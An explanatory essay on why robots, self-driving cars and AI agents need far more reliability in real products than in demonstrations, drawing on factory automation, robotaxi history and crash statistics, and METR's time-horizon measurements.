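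In *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990), Womack, Jones and Roos compared Fremont with a conventional GM plant in Framingham, Massachusetts. Fremont needed 19 hours of labour for a standard set of assembly tasks, compared with 31 at Framingham, and its cars had a third as many defects. Neither plant depended on advanced robots, so the gap came mostly from Toyota's way of organising work, which included tracing each defect to its cause. GM could have had much of the improvement it wanted without the robots, just as the English hospitals got more than half of their improvement from a paper form.

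When Tesla began building the Model 3 at its Fremont factory in 2017, it used far more robots in final assembly than car makers usually do. It planned to reach 5,000 cars a week by the end of the year, but made 2,425 in the entire last quarter.

One robot at Tesla was supposed to lay fibreglass mats on top of the battery packs. Elon Musk, its chief executive, told investors in May 2018 that this had been incredibly difficult to get working because machines are bad at picking up pieces of fluff. Tesla then tested the car without the mats, found no difference in cabin noise and stopped fitting them. It also removed a complex network of conveyors, gave some tasks back to people and set up another assembly line in a large tent. By the time Tesla reached 5,000 cars in a week at the end of June, Musk had written that "humans are underrated" and called the excessive automation his own mistake.

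Both companies could buy robots that did individual tasks well, and car makers had used them for welding for decades. Final assembly is harder to automate because many of the parts are soft or flexible and do not always arrive in the same position. Better robots might have handled Tesla's mats, but that task was unnecessary.

### Humanoid robots in late 2026

Tesla now also builds Optimus in Fremont. Optimus is a *humanoid* robot, shaped roughly like a person. Humanoids have an appeal similar to Baxter's. Factories are laid out for people, so a robot with a person's shape and enough skill could in principle move from one job to another without rebuilding.

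Tesla was making several hundred Optimus robots a week by September 2026, but a report said that their hands break and that the robots cannot apply what they have learned to new situations (relayed in Lambert, 2026, *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*). A month later, Musk was aiming for customer deliveries in late 2027 and still named hands, durability and AI as problems (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

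Other companies, most of them Chinese, already ship humanoids in large numbers. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that nearly 25,000 were shipped in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 70 percent went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and centres that collect data for training robots. The other 30 percent, roughly 7,500 robots, went into real-world work, compared with about 16 percent in 2025.

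Counterpoint Research (2026) counted just over 22,000 shipments in the same six months. Manufacturing received 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, together about 4,000 robots. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) reports that a third firm, Smart Analytics Global, put the total at about 19,100, so the number of robots shipped is also uncertain.

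A factory that has bought a robot may still be testing it. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid robot production surges*, found that most real-world projects at the end of 2025 were small proofs of concept and depended mainly on government subsidies, strategic investments and ties between suppliers and customers.

The sales of Agility Robotics, an American company, give an idea of how much humanoid work customers have paid for. Its robot, Digit, carries plastic bins in warehouses and factories. *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026) compares that revenue, taken from a filing with US regulators, with an operating loss of $140 million in 2025. At the $8,500 a month that Agility plans to charge for its next model, $1.8 million would rent about 18 robots for a year. Digits had worked 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, about as many as 31 full-time employees work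 in a year. However, Agility has an order worth more than $300 million from one customer, to be filled over several years.

Humanoids are slower than people at most jobs for which anyone has published a comparison. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a robot made by the Californian company Figure moves components from containers into trolleys. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) quotes a BMW logistics executive who said in August, "They're still slower than humans." Aitu, a Chinese maker of sewing equipment, is testing robots that feed fabric into machines. Its chief executive put their efficiency at 20 to 30 percent of a worker's in the Chinese news report *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (潮新闻, 2026). That estimate is fairly credible, because a company has no reason to understate the speed of its own product.

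There is at least one exception. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes a robot, the G2, that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker. Conventional machines are also suited to this kind of highly repetitive work with rigid parts.

Robot makers and their customers can describe the same robots very differently. In February 2025 Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet" of its robots was performing "end-to-end operations" for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that only one robot worked at a time, and that it was practising picking up and placing parts outside production hours. The work moved to live production around the end of March, still with one robot doing the same task. Adcock then posted a video of that robot working while a second stood idle beside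 it.

Figure later published its own results in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Over 11 months, its robots ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. Figure's targets were 84 seconds per cycle, more than 99 percent of cycles correct and no human interventions during a shift, but the company doesn't say how often the robots met them. Each cycle involved three parts, so the robots completed about 30,000 cycles in 1,250 hours, or about 150 seconds per cycle. Some of that time may have been spent testing or waiting for the line, so the robots could have been faster when loading.

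People still supervise most of this work. Wang expects humanoids to remain mostly semi-autonomous in the near term, with fixed rules or a remote human operator handling some tasks. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that the robots do individual steps well but cannot run a whole production process without people. A reporter from 潮新闻 visited a Chinese car factory that was training humanoids, but engineers had taken the robots back to the laboratory for adjustment. Other manufacturers gave the same reason for turning down visits.

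Better AI is making the robots more adaptable. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's latest robots completed 56 percent of trials of household tasks, such as folding towels and making beds, in 30 homes that were new to them. A version trained without the company's data on human behaviour completed 9 percent. But 56 percent is far below what a factory would accept, and the higher figures all come from much narrower work. Aitu's robots separate pieces of fabric successfully 97 percent of the time, but only for one category of product and one type of cloth. By Agility's count, its robot Digit moved about 25,000 bins for the car-parts maker Schaeffler with roughly 98 percent accuracy, which would still leave about 500 bins for someone to sort out.

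A factory that uses a humanoid for only one task gets little benefit from the robot's versatility and may be able to do the task with something simpler. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, has said that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". GM is now experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but do not walk. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, says hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are".

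## Why did self-driving cars take decades to carry paying passengers?

Few factories wanted a Baxter, but a lack of demand cannot explain why self-driving cars took so long. Companies spent tens of billions of dollars developing them, and people paid to ride in driverless taxis once they appeared. The early demonstrations were also unusually realistic. In 1995, two research cars each drove most of a very long trip on public highways in ordinary traffic. Waymo opened its first driverless service for the general public 25 years later.

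### Good drives, 1986 to 2010

Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh built its first self-driving vehicle, Navlab 1, in 1986. It was a van full of computers, and by the end of the decade it could reach about 20 miles per hour. In July 1995 two of the university's researchers, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem, rode in a later model, Navlab 5, from Pittsburgh to San Diego. Software steered for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles, or 98.2 percent.

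The steering program converted the camera's picture of the road into a view from above. It then bent that view by different amounts until the lane markings, tyre tracks and other lines along the road came out straight. The best-fitting bend gave the curve of the road, and the position of the lines gave the car's place in its lane. The program worked well on highways, but it only steered. Pomerleau and Jochem operated the accelerator and brakes, so they still had to avoid the car in front.

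Later that year Ernst Dickmanns's team at the Bundeswehr University Munich sent a Mercedes to Denmark and back, about 1,600 kilometres. Their software controlled the accelerator and brakes as well as the steering. The software drove 95 percent of the distance, at times faster than 170 kilometres per hour, and once went 158 kilometres without help. On average, though, the person at the wheel had to step in every 9 kilometres. A taxi with that record would need a driver's help on about half of its 7-kilometre trips.

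In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, offered $1 million to any team whose vehicle could cross 142 miles of desert with nobody aboard. The best one travelled 7.4 miles. Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year, and Stanford University's won. DARPA held its 2007 Urban Challenge on the streets of a closed air force base, where the vehicles had to follow traffic rules among one another and cars with human drivers. Six of the eleven finalists finished, but DARPA had left out pedestrians and traffic lights.

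Google hired leading members of the winning teams and in 2009 set them the goal of having a car drive ten 100-mile routes in California without anyone touching the controls. The team had to complete each route only once, and finished all ten in about a year and a half. When the project became public in October 2010, its cars had driven about 1,000 miles with no human intervention and more than 140,000 with occasional intervention.

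### What the good drives left out

Most driving is routine, so a program that can do the routine part looks almost finished. The rest is a *long tail* of many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. One of Google's cars came across a woman in an electric wheelchair who was chasing a duck around the road with a broom. Engineers can prepare a car for any such case once they have seen it, but the next one will be different. If there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles, it will meet one of them every 1,000 miles. If the engineers prepare it for a hundred of these kinds, that distance grows only to 1,010 miles.

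Other road users are hard to predict, partly because they react to what the car does. In a 2009 test, a Google car got stuck at a four-way stop because it was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. In February 2016, another Google car had to steer around sandbags in Mountain View, California. Both the software and the test driver predicted that a bus coming up from behind would let the car in, but the bus kept going and the two collided at low speed.

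Maps made part of the problem easier. Before Waymo opens in a city, its staff drive the streets and record a detailed three-dimensional map of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. A car can then find its position by comparing the map with what its sensors detect, and it doesn't have to work out the layout of each junction as it arrives. But Waymo has to repeat this work in each new place. According to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026), the company still begins with mapping and with specialist drivers at the wheel. Roadworks are especially awkward because they may change the lanes after the map is made.

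Engineers find rare situations by driving, but the data loop that Narayanan and Kapoor describe stayed small for years because each test car needed a trained person inside. Kothari recounts in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Waymo's first 10 million miles took ten years and its next 10 million took about one. In the second quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars drove 50.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo also drove billions of miles in simulation, where engineers could replay a difficult moment with many variations, but only if they already knew about the moment or had thought of it.

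### Taking out the driver

A person at the wheel makes a test safer but makes its results harder to interpret. When the person takes over, nobody knows whether the car would have crashed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how, after each takeover, the company's engineers simulated what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. They counted simulated collisions along with real ones and found 47 collisions and minor contacts over 6.1 million miles, 29 of them only in simulation. That was enough driving to detect fairly large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but serious collisions are much rarer, so measuring their rate takes more driving.

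Google had also learned that it could not rely on ordinary people as backup drivers. In 2013 it lent employees cars that drove themselves on highways and asked the employees to stay alert. Cameras recorded some of them using their phones or putting on make-up, and one fell asleep. The company gave up on a car that shares the driving, which it could have sold years earlier, and worked on one that needs no driver.

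In October 2015 Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin, Texas, in a Google car without a steering wheel or pedals. Waymo started charging passengers in Phoenix in December 2018, but those cars usually had a safety driver, and it opened driverless rides to everyone only in October 2020. Arizona's law did not cause that last delay, because the governor had expressly permitted cars with nobody inside in March 2018. Waymo could have opened the service at any time in the next two and a half years but judged that it was not ready.

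A car without a driver can still ask remote staff for help. The companies would not tell Senator Markey's office how often this happens, but Waymo files some data on it with a California regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 161,824 remote assistance stops over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. That is one stop about every 206 miles, or four per hundred rides. The true rate may be higher, since a count of stops could miss requests that staff answered while the car was moving.

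Even so, help seems to be far rarer than Brooks's claim of once every couple of minutes. California has about 73 stops an hour, roughly one for each of the 70 or so remote staff on duty nationwide. But the number of stops per mile did not fall between the second and third quarters, so for now the need for remote help is growing as fast as the driving.

### Uber, Argo and Cruise

Several well-funded competitors dropped out, for different reasons. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, and the company's programme never recovered.

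The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, early enough for the car to stop. But the software kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. It did not detect that a crash was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact, and it then waited another second because Uber had added a delay to prevent unnecessary emergency braking.

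The person at the wheel was watching a television programme on a phone. The NTSB named this inattention as the probable cause of the crash and also blamed Uber's poor safety culture. Some months earlier, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked whether that person was watching the road. Developers expect test cars to make mistakes, and Uber had weakened the main protection against them. It resumed small-scale testing that December and handed the programme to another developer, Aurora, in a deal announced two years later.

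Argo AI had a working demonstration but closed for lack of money, unable to say when it would become a business. Ford and Volkswagen had put billions of dollars into the company, and in May 2022 it was running cars without drivers in Miami and Austin, with only employees on board. It then failed to attract new investors, and its owners shut it down that October. Ford wrote off $2.7 billion and shifted its spending to driver assistance, which it could sell sooner. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off.

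Cruise, owned by General Motors, got much further and began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in June 2022. On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The software wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the car pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

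Cruise employees knew about the dragging when they met officials the next day, but they did not mention it. They played a video of the crash that was meant to show it, but a bad connection interrupted the video. A law firm that Cruise hired reported finding no plan to deceive, but it described poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and Cruise later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. GM stopped paying for the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

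Candour might not have saved Cruise, because its cars also had a worse crash record than Waymo's. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was below the human benchmark over about a million driverless miles, while Cruise's was well above it over about three quarters of a million. Most such crashes are minor, but Cruise had opened to the public with a car that crashed more often than a human driver, and GM would have had to pay to improve it while Waymo expanded.

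### Tesla's other route

Tesla avoided the small data loop by selling its test cars to customers, who act as the safety drivers. Since 2020 it has given a growing number of them software that drives on city streets while they supervise, and they have driven billions of miles with it. The cars rely on cameras, without the laser sensors that Waymo uses, and do not need a detailed map of each city.

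Tesla had a huge supply of data from ordinary driving but still trailed Waymo in launching driverless taxis, which suggests that data was not the only thing missing. Tesla started carrying taxi passengers in June 2025, with 10 to 12 cars in Austin and an employee in each one. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet seemed to be running without these employees by August 2026. The comparison with Waymo is imperfect because Tesla had also chosen the harder problem of driving with cameras alone.

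Tesla has expanded fast since then. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that the company's unsupervised mileage rose from 380,000 miles in late July to over a million by 3 September. Kothari reports in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* that Tesla was serving eight cities in Texas and Florida in November. Those states restrict driverless cars less than other states do. In the San Francisco Bay Area, drivers still supervised Tesla's taxis.

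On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, without saying whether they included supervised ones. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, put Tesla's best driverless week up to mid-October at 558,000 miles. If the 10 million excluded supervised miles, the fleet must have averaged more than 800,000 a week after that, which is possible but about 50% above that record. Waymo averaged 3.9 million miles a week in the spring. Elon Musk claimed victory only in Austin, where Tesla drove 438,000 miles in its latest week, slightly more than Waymo's weekly average several months earlier.

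### Waymo's service in late 2026

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) counts 15 US cities with Waymo service, which the company groups into 13 operating areas. Its fleet seems to be 4,488 cars, the number covered by two recalls (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

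Most of the passengers are in California, where Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in September 2026, its busiest month in the state and 50 percent more than a year earlier. That is about 357,000 a week, perhaps 70 percent of the national total. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that in August the state approved a much larger service area, including Sacramento and San Diego.

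In the third quarter, Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9 percent of their miles without a rider, up from 41.1 percent in the second. For services like Uber and Lyft, California's Air Resources Board put the share of miles without passengers at 38.5 percent in 2018. Hubbard suggests that Waymo's fleet may have grown faster than demand, that the company may have been preparing new areas, or that interrupted freeway service left cars in the wrong places. Empty miles bring in no fares but need as much remote help as miles with riders.

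Waymo does not publish its profits or losses, but the division of Google's parent company, Alphabet, that includes Waymo and some smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter. Investors are still willing to fund growth. Waymo raised $16 billion in February and borrowed another $5 billion in October. Argo closed because it could not find such investors.

Freeways, where the 1995 cars did so well, are currently closed to Waymo's driverless cars. The company began carrying passengers on California freeways only in November 2025, after years of testing. In May 2026 it stopped freeway rides nationwide because cars had entered construction zones, and it gradually resumed them from late July. On 5 November three cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another car used the shoulder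 to try to get past police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's freeway operation, calling it an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo also stopped carrying passengers on freeways everywhere else. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company must show the department it has fixed the underlying problems before it can return. Waymo's recall filing lists eleven incidents with closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury, but Waymo still had no permanent fix by the end of November.

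Keeping a car in its lane on an open freeway was largely solved by 1995. Recognising that workers have closed the lane is one of the many less common situations a self-driving car must also handle, and closures happen often enough to stop Waymo's whole freeway service. Its taxis kept running on city streets, where a car that can't interpret a situation can usually slow down and stop without much danger.

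### Are the cars safer than people?

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. It reports 82 percent fewer crashes with an injury (about 185, where human drivers would have had about 1,025) and 95 percent fewer with a serious injury or death (about 3, where human drivers would have had 58). The second percentage is based on very few crashes, but even nine would have been a reduction of more than 80 percent.

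To compare driverless cars with human drivers, researchers count all the driverless cars' crashes, whoever was at fault, and estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. Human drivers' crashes are harder to count because people don't report every minor one to the police, so researchers adjust for the missing ones. In an early Waymo study of 7.1 million miles, they also corrected for the types of vehicle and road.

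Waymo's employees did much of this research, so outside checks are valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, analysed about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the institute found 68 percent fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers had. In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo did not open to the public there until March 2025, so the Austin result comes from comparatively little driving.

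Insurance claims offer another way to avoid the problem of unreported crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles that found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries. The reductions were nearly as large, at 86 and 90 percent, against recent models with modern driver assistance, which suggests that the age of the comparison cars explains little of the difference.

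*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types, so it does not depend on Waymo's mileage or on an estimate of human crash rates. This method cannot show how often crashes happen, but the results are useful support for Waymo's finding that the cars have an especially large advantage at intersections.

Critics object more to what the comparison covers than to its arithmetic. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the recorded miles were driven by a system that has since changed. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, since the average includes drunk and drowsy drivers. Waymo recognised this in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020),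 where it looked for a benchmark closer to a competent, careful driver.

None of these objections makes it likely that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Several methods show large reductions in crashes, too large to be explained by modest errors in the benchmark. The freeway incidents are a more serious limitation. Waymo has used human benchmarks from surface streets, and crash statistics don't include a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone. Regulators judged the danger to road workers from the near misses.

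### A failure or a delay?

Someone who gave up on driverless taxis after the Tempe crash, or when Argo closed in 2022, would have seemed right only briefly. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives ridership figures for 2023 and 2025, and Waymo has since announced two more milestones.

| Date | Waymo rides per week | Doubling time since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | |
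| April 2025 | 250,000 | 5 months |
| February 2026 | more than 400,000 | about 15 months |
| November 2026 | more than 500,000 | about 28 months |

Like Waymo, Baidu charges for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. It has done so in China since August 2022, and it reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week in the autumn of 2025.

Waymo's growth has slowed. eWeek noted that at its earlier pace the company would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026, but it reached less than half that. The later figures are round numbers, so the doubling times are rough, but California's data also show a slowdown, with weekly rides only 8 percent higher in September than in April. The summer dip coincided with the first freeway pause, and a second pause began in November. A shortage of cars probably doesn't explain the slowdown, at least in California, because the fleet was growing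 and more of its miles were driven without passengers.

Driverless taxis therefore arrived late, and so far they fill a narrower role than the early drives suggested. Dickmanns's Mercedes could travel from Munich to Denmark with a driver ready to take over. A Waymo car has no driver, but it stays within the part of a city that the company has prepared. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, and at the pace of spring 2026, Waymo's cars would account for roughly one mile in every 16,000.

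## How much more reliability does a product need than a demonstration?

Waymo's cars in California stop for remote help about four times per hundred rides. They are involved in a crash that injures someone roughly once in 180,000 rides, if a ride takes about eight miles of driving. The service is about 96 percent reliable by the first measure and about 99.9995 percent reliable by the second. Waymo can operate with both figures because a stop takes only a little of somebody's time, while a company can lose its permit over an injury. The reliability a product needs depends on how serious the consequences of its failures are, and in a demonstration they are usually minor.

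### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in *nines*. One nine means success 90 percent of the time, two nines 99 percent and three nines 99.9 percent, so each additional nine cuts failures by 90 percent. A taxi service that gives half a million rides a week would fail 50,000 times a week with one nine, 500 times with three nines and five times with five nines.

Karpathy told Patel that self-driving took so long because it was a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work". People sometimes retell this as each nine taking as much work as all the earlier ones combined. In that version, reaching five nines would take sixteen times as much work as the first nine, rather than five times.

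Little evidence supports either version. Karpathy's comes from his five years at Tesla. He thought the team got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in that time, though he wasn't sure. That is about two years per nine. But if a company keeps adding engineers, computers and cars, each nine can take the same time and still take more work than the last.

In theory, the work needed to add each nine depends on how quickly the causes of failure get rarer along the long tail. Suppose each failure comes from a particular kind of situation, and engineers fix the most common kinds first. If each kind is 10 percent rarer than the one before it, 22 fixes remove nine tenths of the failures, and another 22 remove nine tenths of the rest. Each nine then takes the same number of fixes, as in Karpathy's version. But if the tenth kind is a hundredth as common as the first, and the hundredth kind a ten-thousandth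 as common, the first nine takes six fixes, the second about 60 in total, and the third about 600. The version in which the total doubles with each nine lies between these two cases.

Engineers also have to find a failure before they can fix it. Each added nine of reliability makes failures ten times rarer, so a test fleet has to drive ten times as far to find the same number. Waymo's fleet grew fast enough to help with this. A company that expands its testing this way might gain nines at a steady pace, but each one would still take more driving than the last.

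Patel objected that self-driving teams spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which newer AI models already have. If someone waves a car down the road, such a model may understand the gesture without specific training. Deploying AI in a new field might then be more like taking a self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but does not take ten years. Karpathy was not fully convinced, because language models still had many gaps. Patel's argument is a good reason to expect the early nines to take less work now, since one general ability can replace many separate fixes. The later nines depend on whatever that ability does not cover, so it is less clear that they will take less work too.

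### How errors compound over a long task

A job usually takes more steps than a demonstration. If each of a task's n steps succeeds with probability p, and errors are independent and uncorrected, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95 percent per step, a system would complete a 20-step task only 36 percent of the time. To complete it 99 percent of the time, the system would need a success rate of 99.95 percent per step.

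People usually correct themselves as they work, and so do the better AI systems. If a system detects and repairs a share d of its errors, the failure rate of each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − d). Repairing nine errors in ten therefore adds one nine to the reliability of every step, for example raising it from 99% to 99.9%.

| Success rate per step | 20 steps, no repair | 20 steps, nine errors in ten repaired |
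|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.8% |

The last column assumes that every repair works. If the system detects nine in ten errors but its second attempt at a step is only as reliable as its first, the 90 percent in the top row falls to 86 percent.

A second attempt is even less useful if it fails for the same reason as the first. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI can do, has tested this with *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, performed on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. Trying again could help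 only with the remaining third, where the agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

Some errors are also easier to undo than others. A coding agent can run its program, see an error message and restore the previous version, but nobody could undo Uber's fatal crash in Tempe. Some software errors can't be undone either, such as Karpathy's example of a security flaw that leaks millions of people's Social Security numbers. An agent's own tests may miss such a flaw because the program otherwise works as intended.

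### When is a system reliable enough?

A simple rule shows how much reliability a business needs. Let s be what the business saves each time a machine does a task, f the machine's failure rate, L the cost of a failure, and c the cost of checking each result. Automation pays if

s > f × L + c.

If a task saves $10 and a failure costs $2,000, the failure rate must stay below 10/2,000, or 0.5 percent, for the system to save money. Adding a $4 check to each task would lower that limit to 0.3 percent if the check caught nothing. If it caught nine in ten failures before they did any harm, the limit would rise to about 3 percent, ignoring the cost of redoing the rejected work. A moderately unreliable system can therefore be worth using when its output is cheap to check.

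Each tenfold increase in the cost of a failure requires about one more nine of reliability. With the same $10 saving and no checks, a system whose failures cost $200 needs to be 95 percent reliable, and one whose failures cost $20,000 needs to be 99.95 percent reliable. XCON was useful at 95 to 98 percent because a technician could usually fix a mistake in a computer order. The same accuracy would be far too low for a car that had to recognise pedestrians.

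People also make mistakes, so a fair comparison counts only the failures the machine adds. If workers already fail at the $2,000 task 0.3 percent of the time, the business would break even with a machine that failed 0.8 percent of the time. But the company that makes the machine may not make the same comparison. A robotaxi company, for example, pays for its own cars' crashes and earns nothing from the human crashes it prevents, so it may need its cars to be considerably safer than human drivers before it can afford to run them, even though the public would benefit sooner.

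The rule also assumes that the user knows the failure rate for the specific task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) examines what happens when the user knows only an average. Gans compares an AI model's knowledge to a bridge with pylons at uneven intervals, where long spans are more dangerous than short ones. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone who walks across spends 80 percent of the distance on the long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. The 5-metre average would mislead a person who can safely use only spans of up to 6 metres.

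Gans's model is deliberately simplified, and a benchmark need not underweight hard cases in this way. His more useful point for adoption is that users who can tell the safe spans from the dangerous ones can benefit from a system too unreliable to trust with everything. The GPT-5 results illustrate this. Suppose each task saves $10 and each failure costs $30. An agent that fails half the time loses $5 per task on average, but a user who could pick out the third of tasks on which it always succeeds would gain the full $10 on each. Gans argues that users may be slow to learn which tasks are safe, especially when small differences between tasks greatly affect the result.

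### How much testing would prove it?

Proving that a system is reliable enough may take a long time, even when it is. If a system fails at a rate f, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below f, a tester needs enough failure-free trials to bring that chance down to 5 percent, or about 3/f. The business with the 0.5 percent limit would need about 600 successes in a row. At the same confidence level, a single flawless ride like Karpathy's rules out only a car that completes fewer than one ride in twenty.

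Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur at a constant rate r per mile, the chance of driving m miles without one is e^(−rm). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

m = ln 20 / r = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, and at that pace they would need a little over two years.

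The California fleet would need at least two years to pass this test. A single death would extend that time by raising the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Even a car 80 percent safer than human drivers would have only a 55 percent chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. Passing would show only that the car is no worse than human drivers. To measure its death rate to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe roughly 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or more than 40 years at the pace of Waymo's whole fleet in the spring of 2026.

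The calculation also assumes that one unchanging system drove all the miles, but Waymo keeps updating its software. A developer that restarted the count after every update might never finish, so in practice it has to argue that the new version is at least as safe as the old one.

Milder crashes happen more often, so they provide evidence much sooner. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers would have had about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. If Waymo's cars really have 82 percent fewer, two million miles of driving would give researchers a better than 80 percent chance of showing, with 95 percent confidence, that the cars have a lower injury-crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's fleet drove that far in about four days in the spring of 2026.

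But a low rate of mild crashes is only indirect evidence about deaths, because a machine's mix of accidents may differ from a person's. Cruise's car, for example, pulled over with a pedestrian under it just after hitting her, which most human drivers would not do. Researchers who rely on milder crashes therefore also need to examine how the machine behaves in rare, dangerous situations, because an average over ordinary driving includes few of them.

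### AI agents at 50 and 80 percent

METR's measurements of AI agents show how much requiring higher reliability can change an estimate of what AI can do. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to task length. The *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of success, and the *80 percent time horizon* is the length at which it predicts an 80 percent chance. Both measure task difficulty in human working time, and agents are typically several times faster than humans.

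In February 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 63 minutes. METR corrected an error in its method the next month, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours. On either figure, someone who needs the agent to succeed 80 percent of the time can only give it tasks less than a tenth as long as someone who accepts 50 percent can.

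Compounding errors explain only part of this large difference. If an agent made fatal errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, its 80 percent horizon would be about a third of its 50 percent horizon. The real gap is wider mainly because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for an agent. It fails some quite short tasks every time, as METR found with GPT-5, so its success rate falls below 80 percent long before the typical task becomes too hard.

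METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the February curve for Opus 4.6 to 99 percent gives a task length of about eight seconds. This extrapolation is unreliable, since the agent can plainly do many longer tasks almost every time, so the curve is of little use to a business that needs 99 percent reliability.

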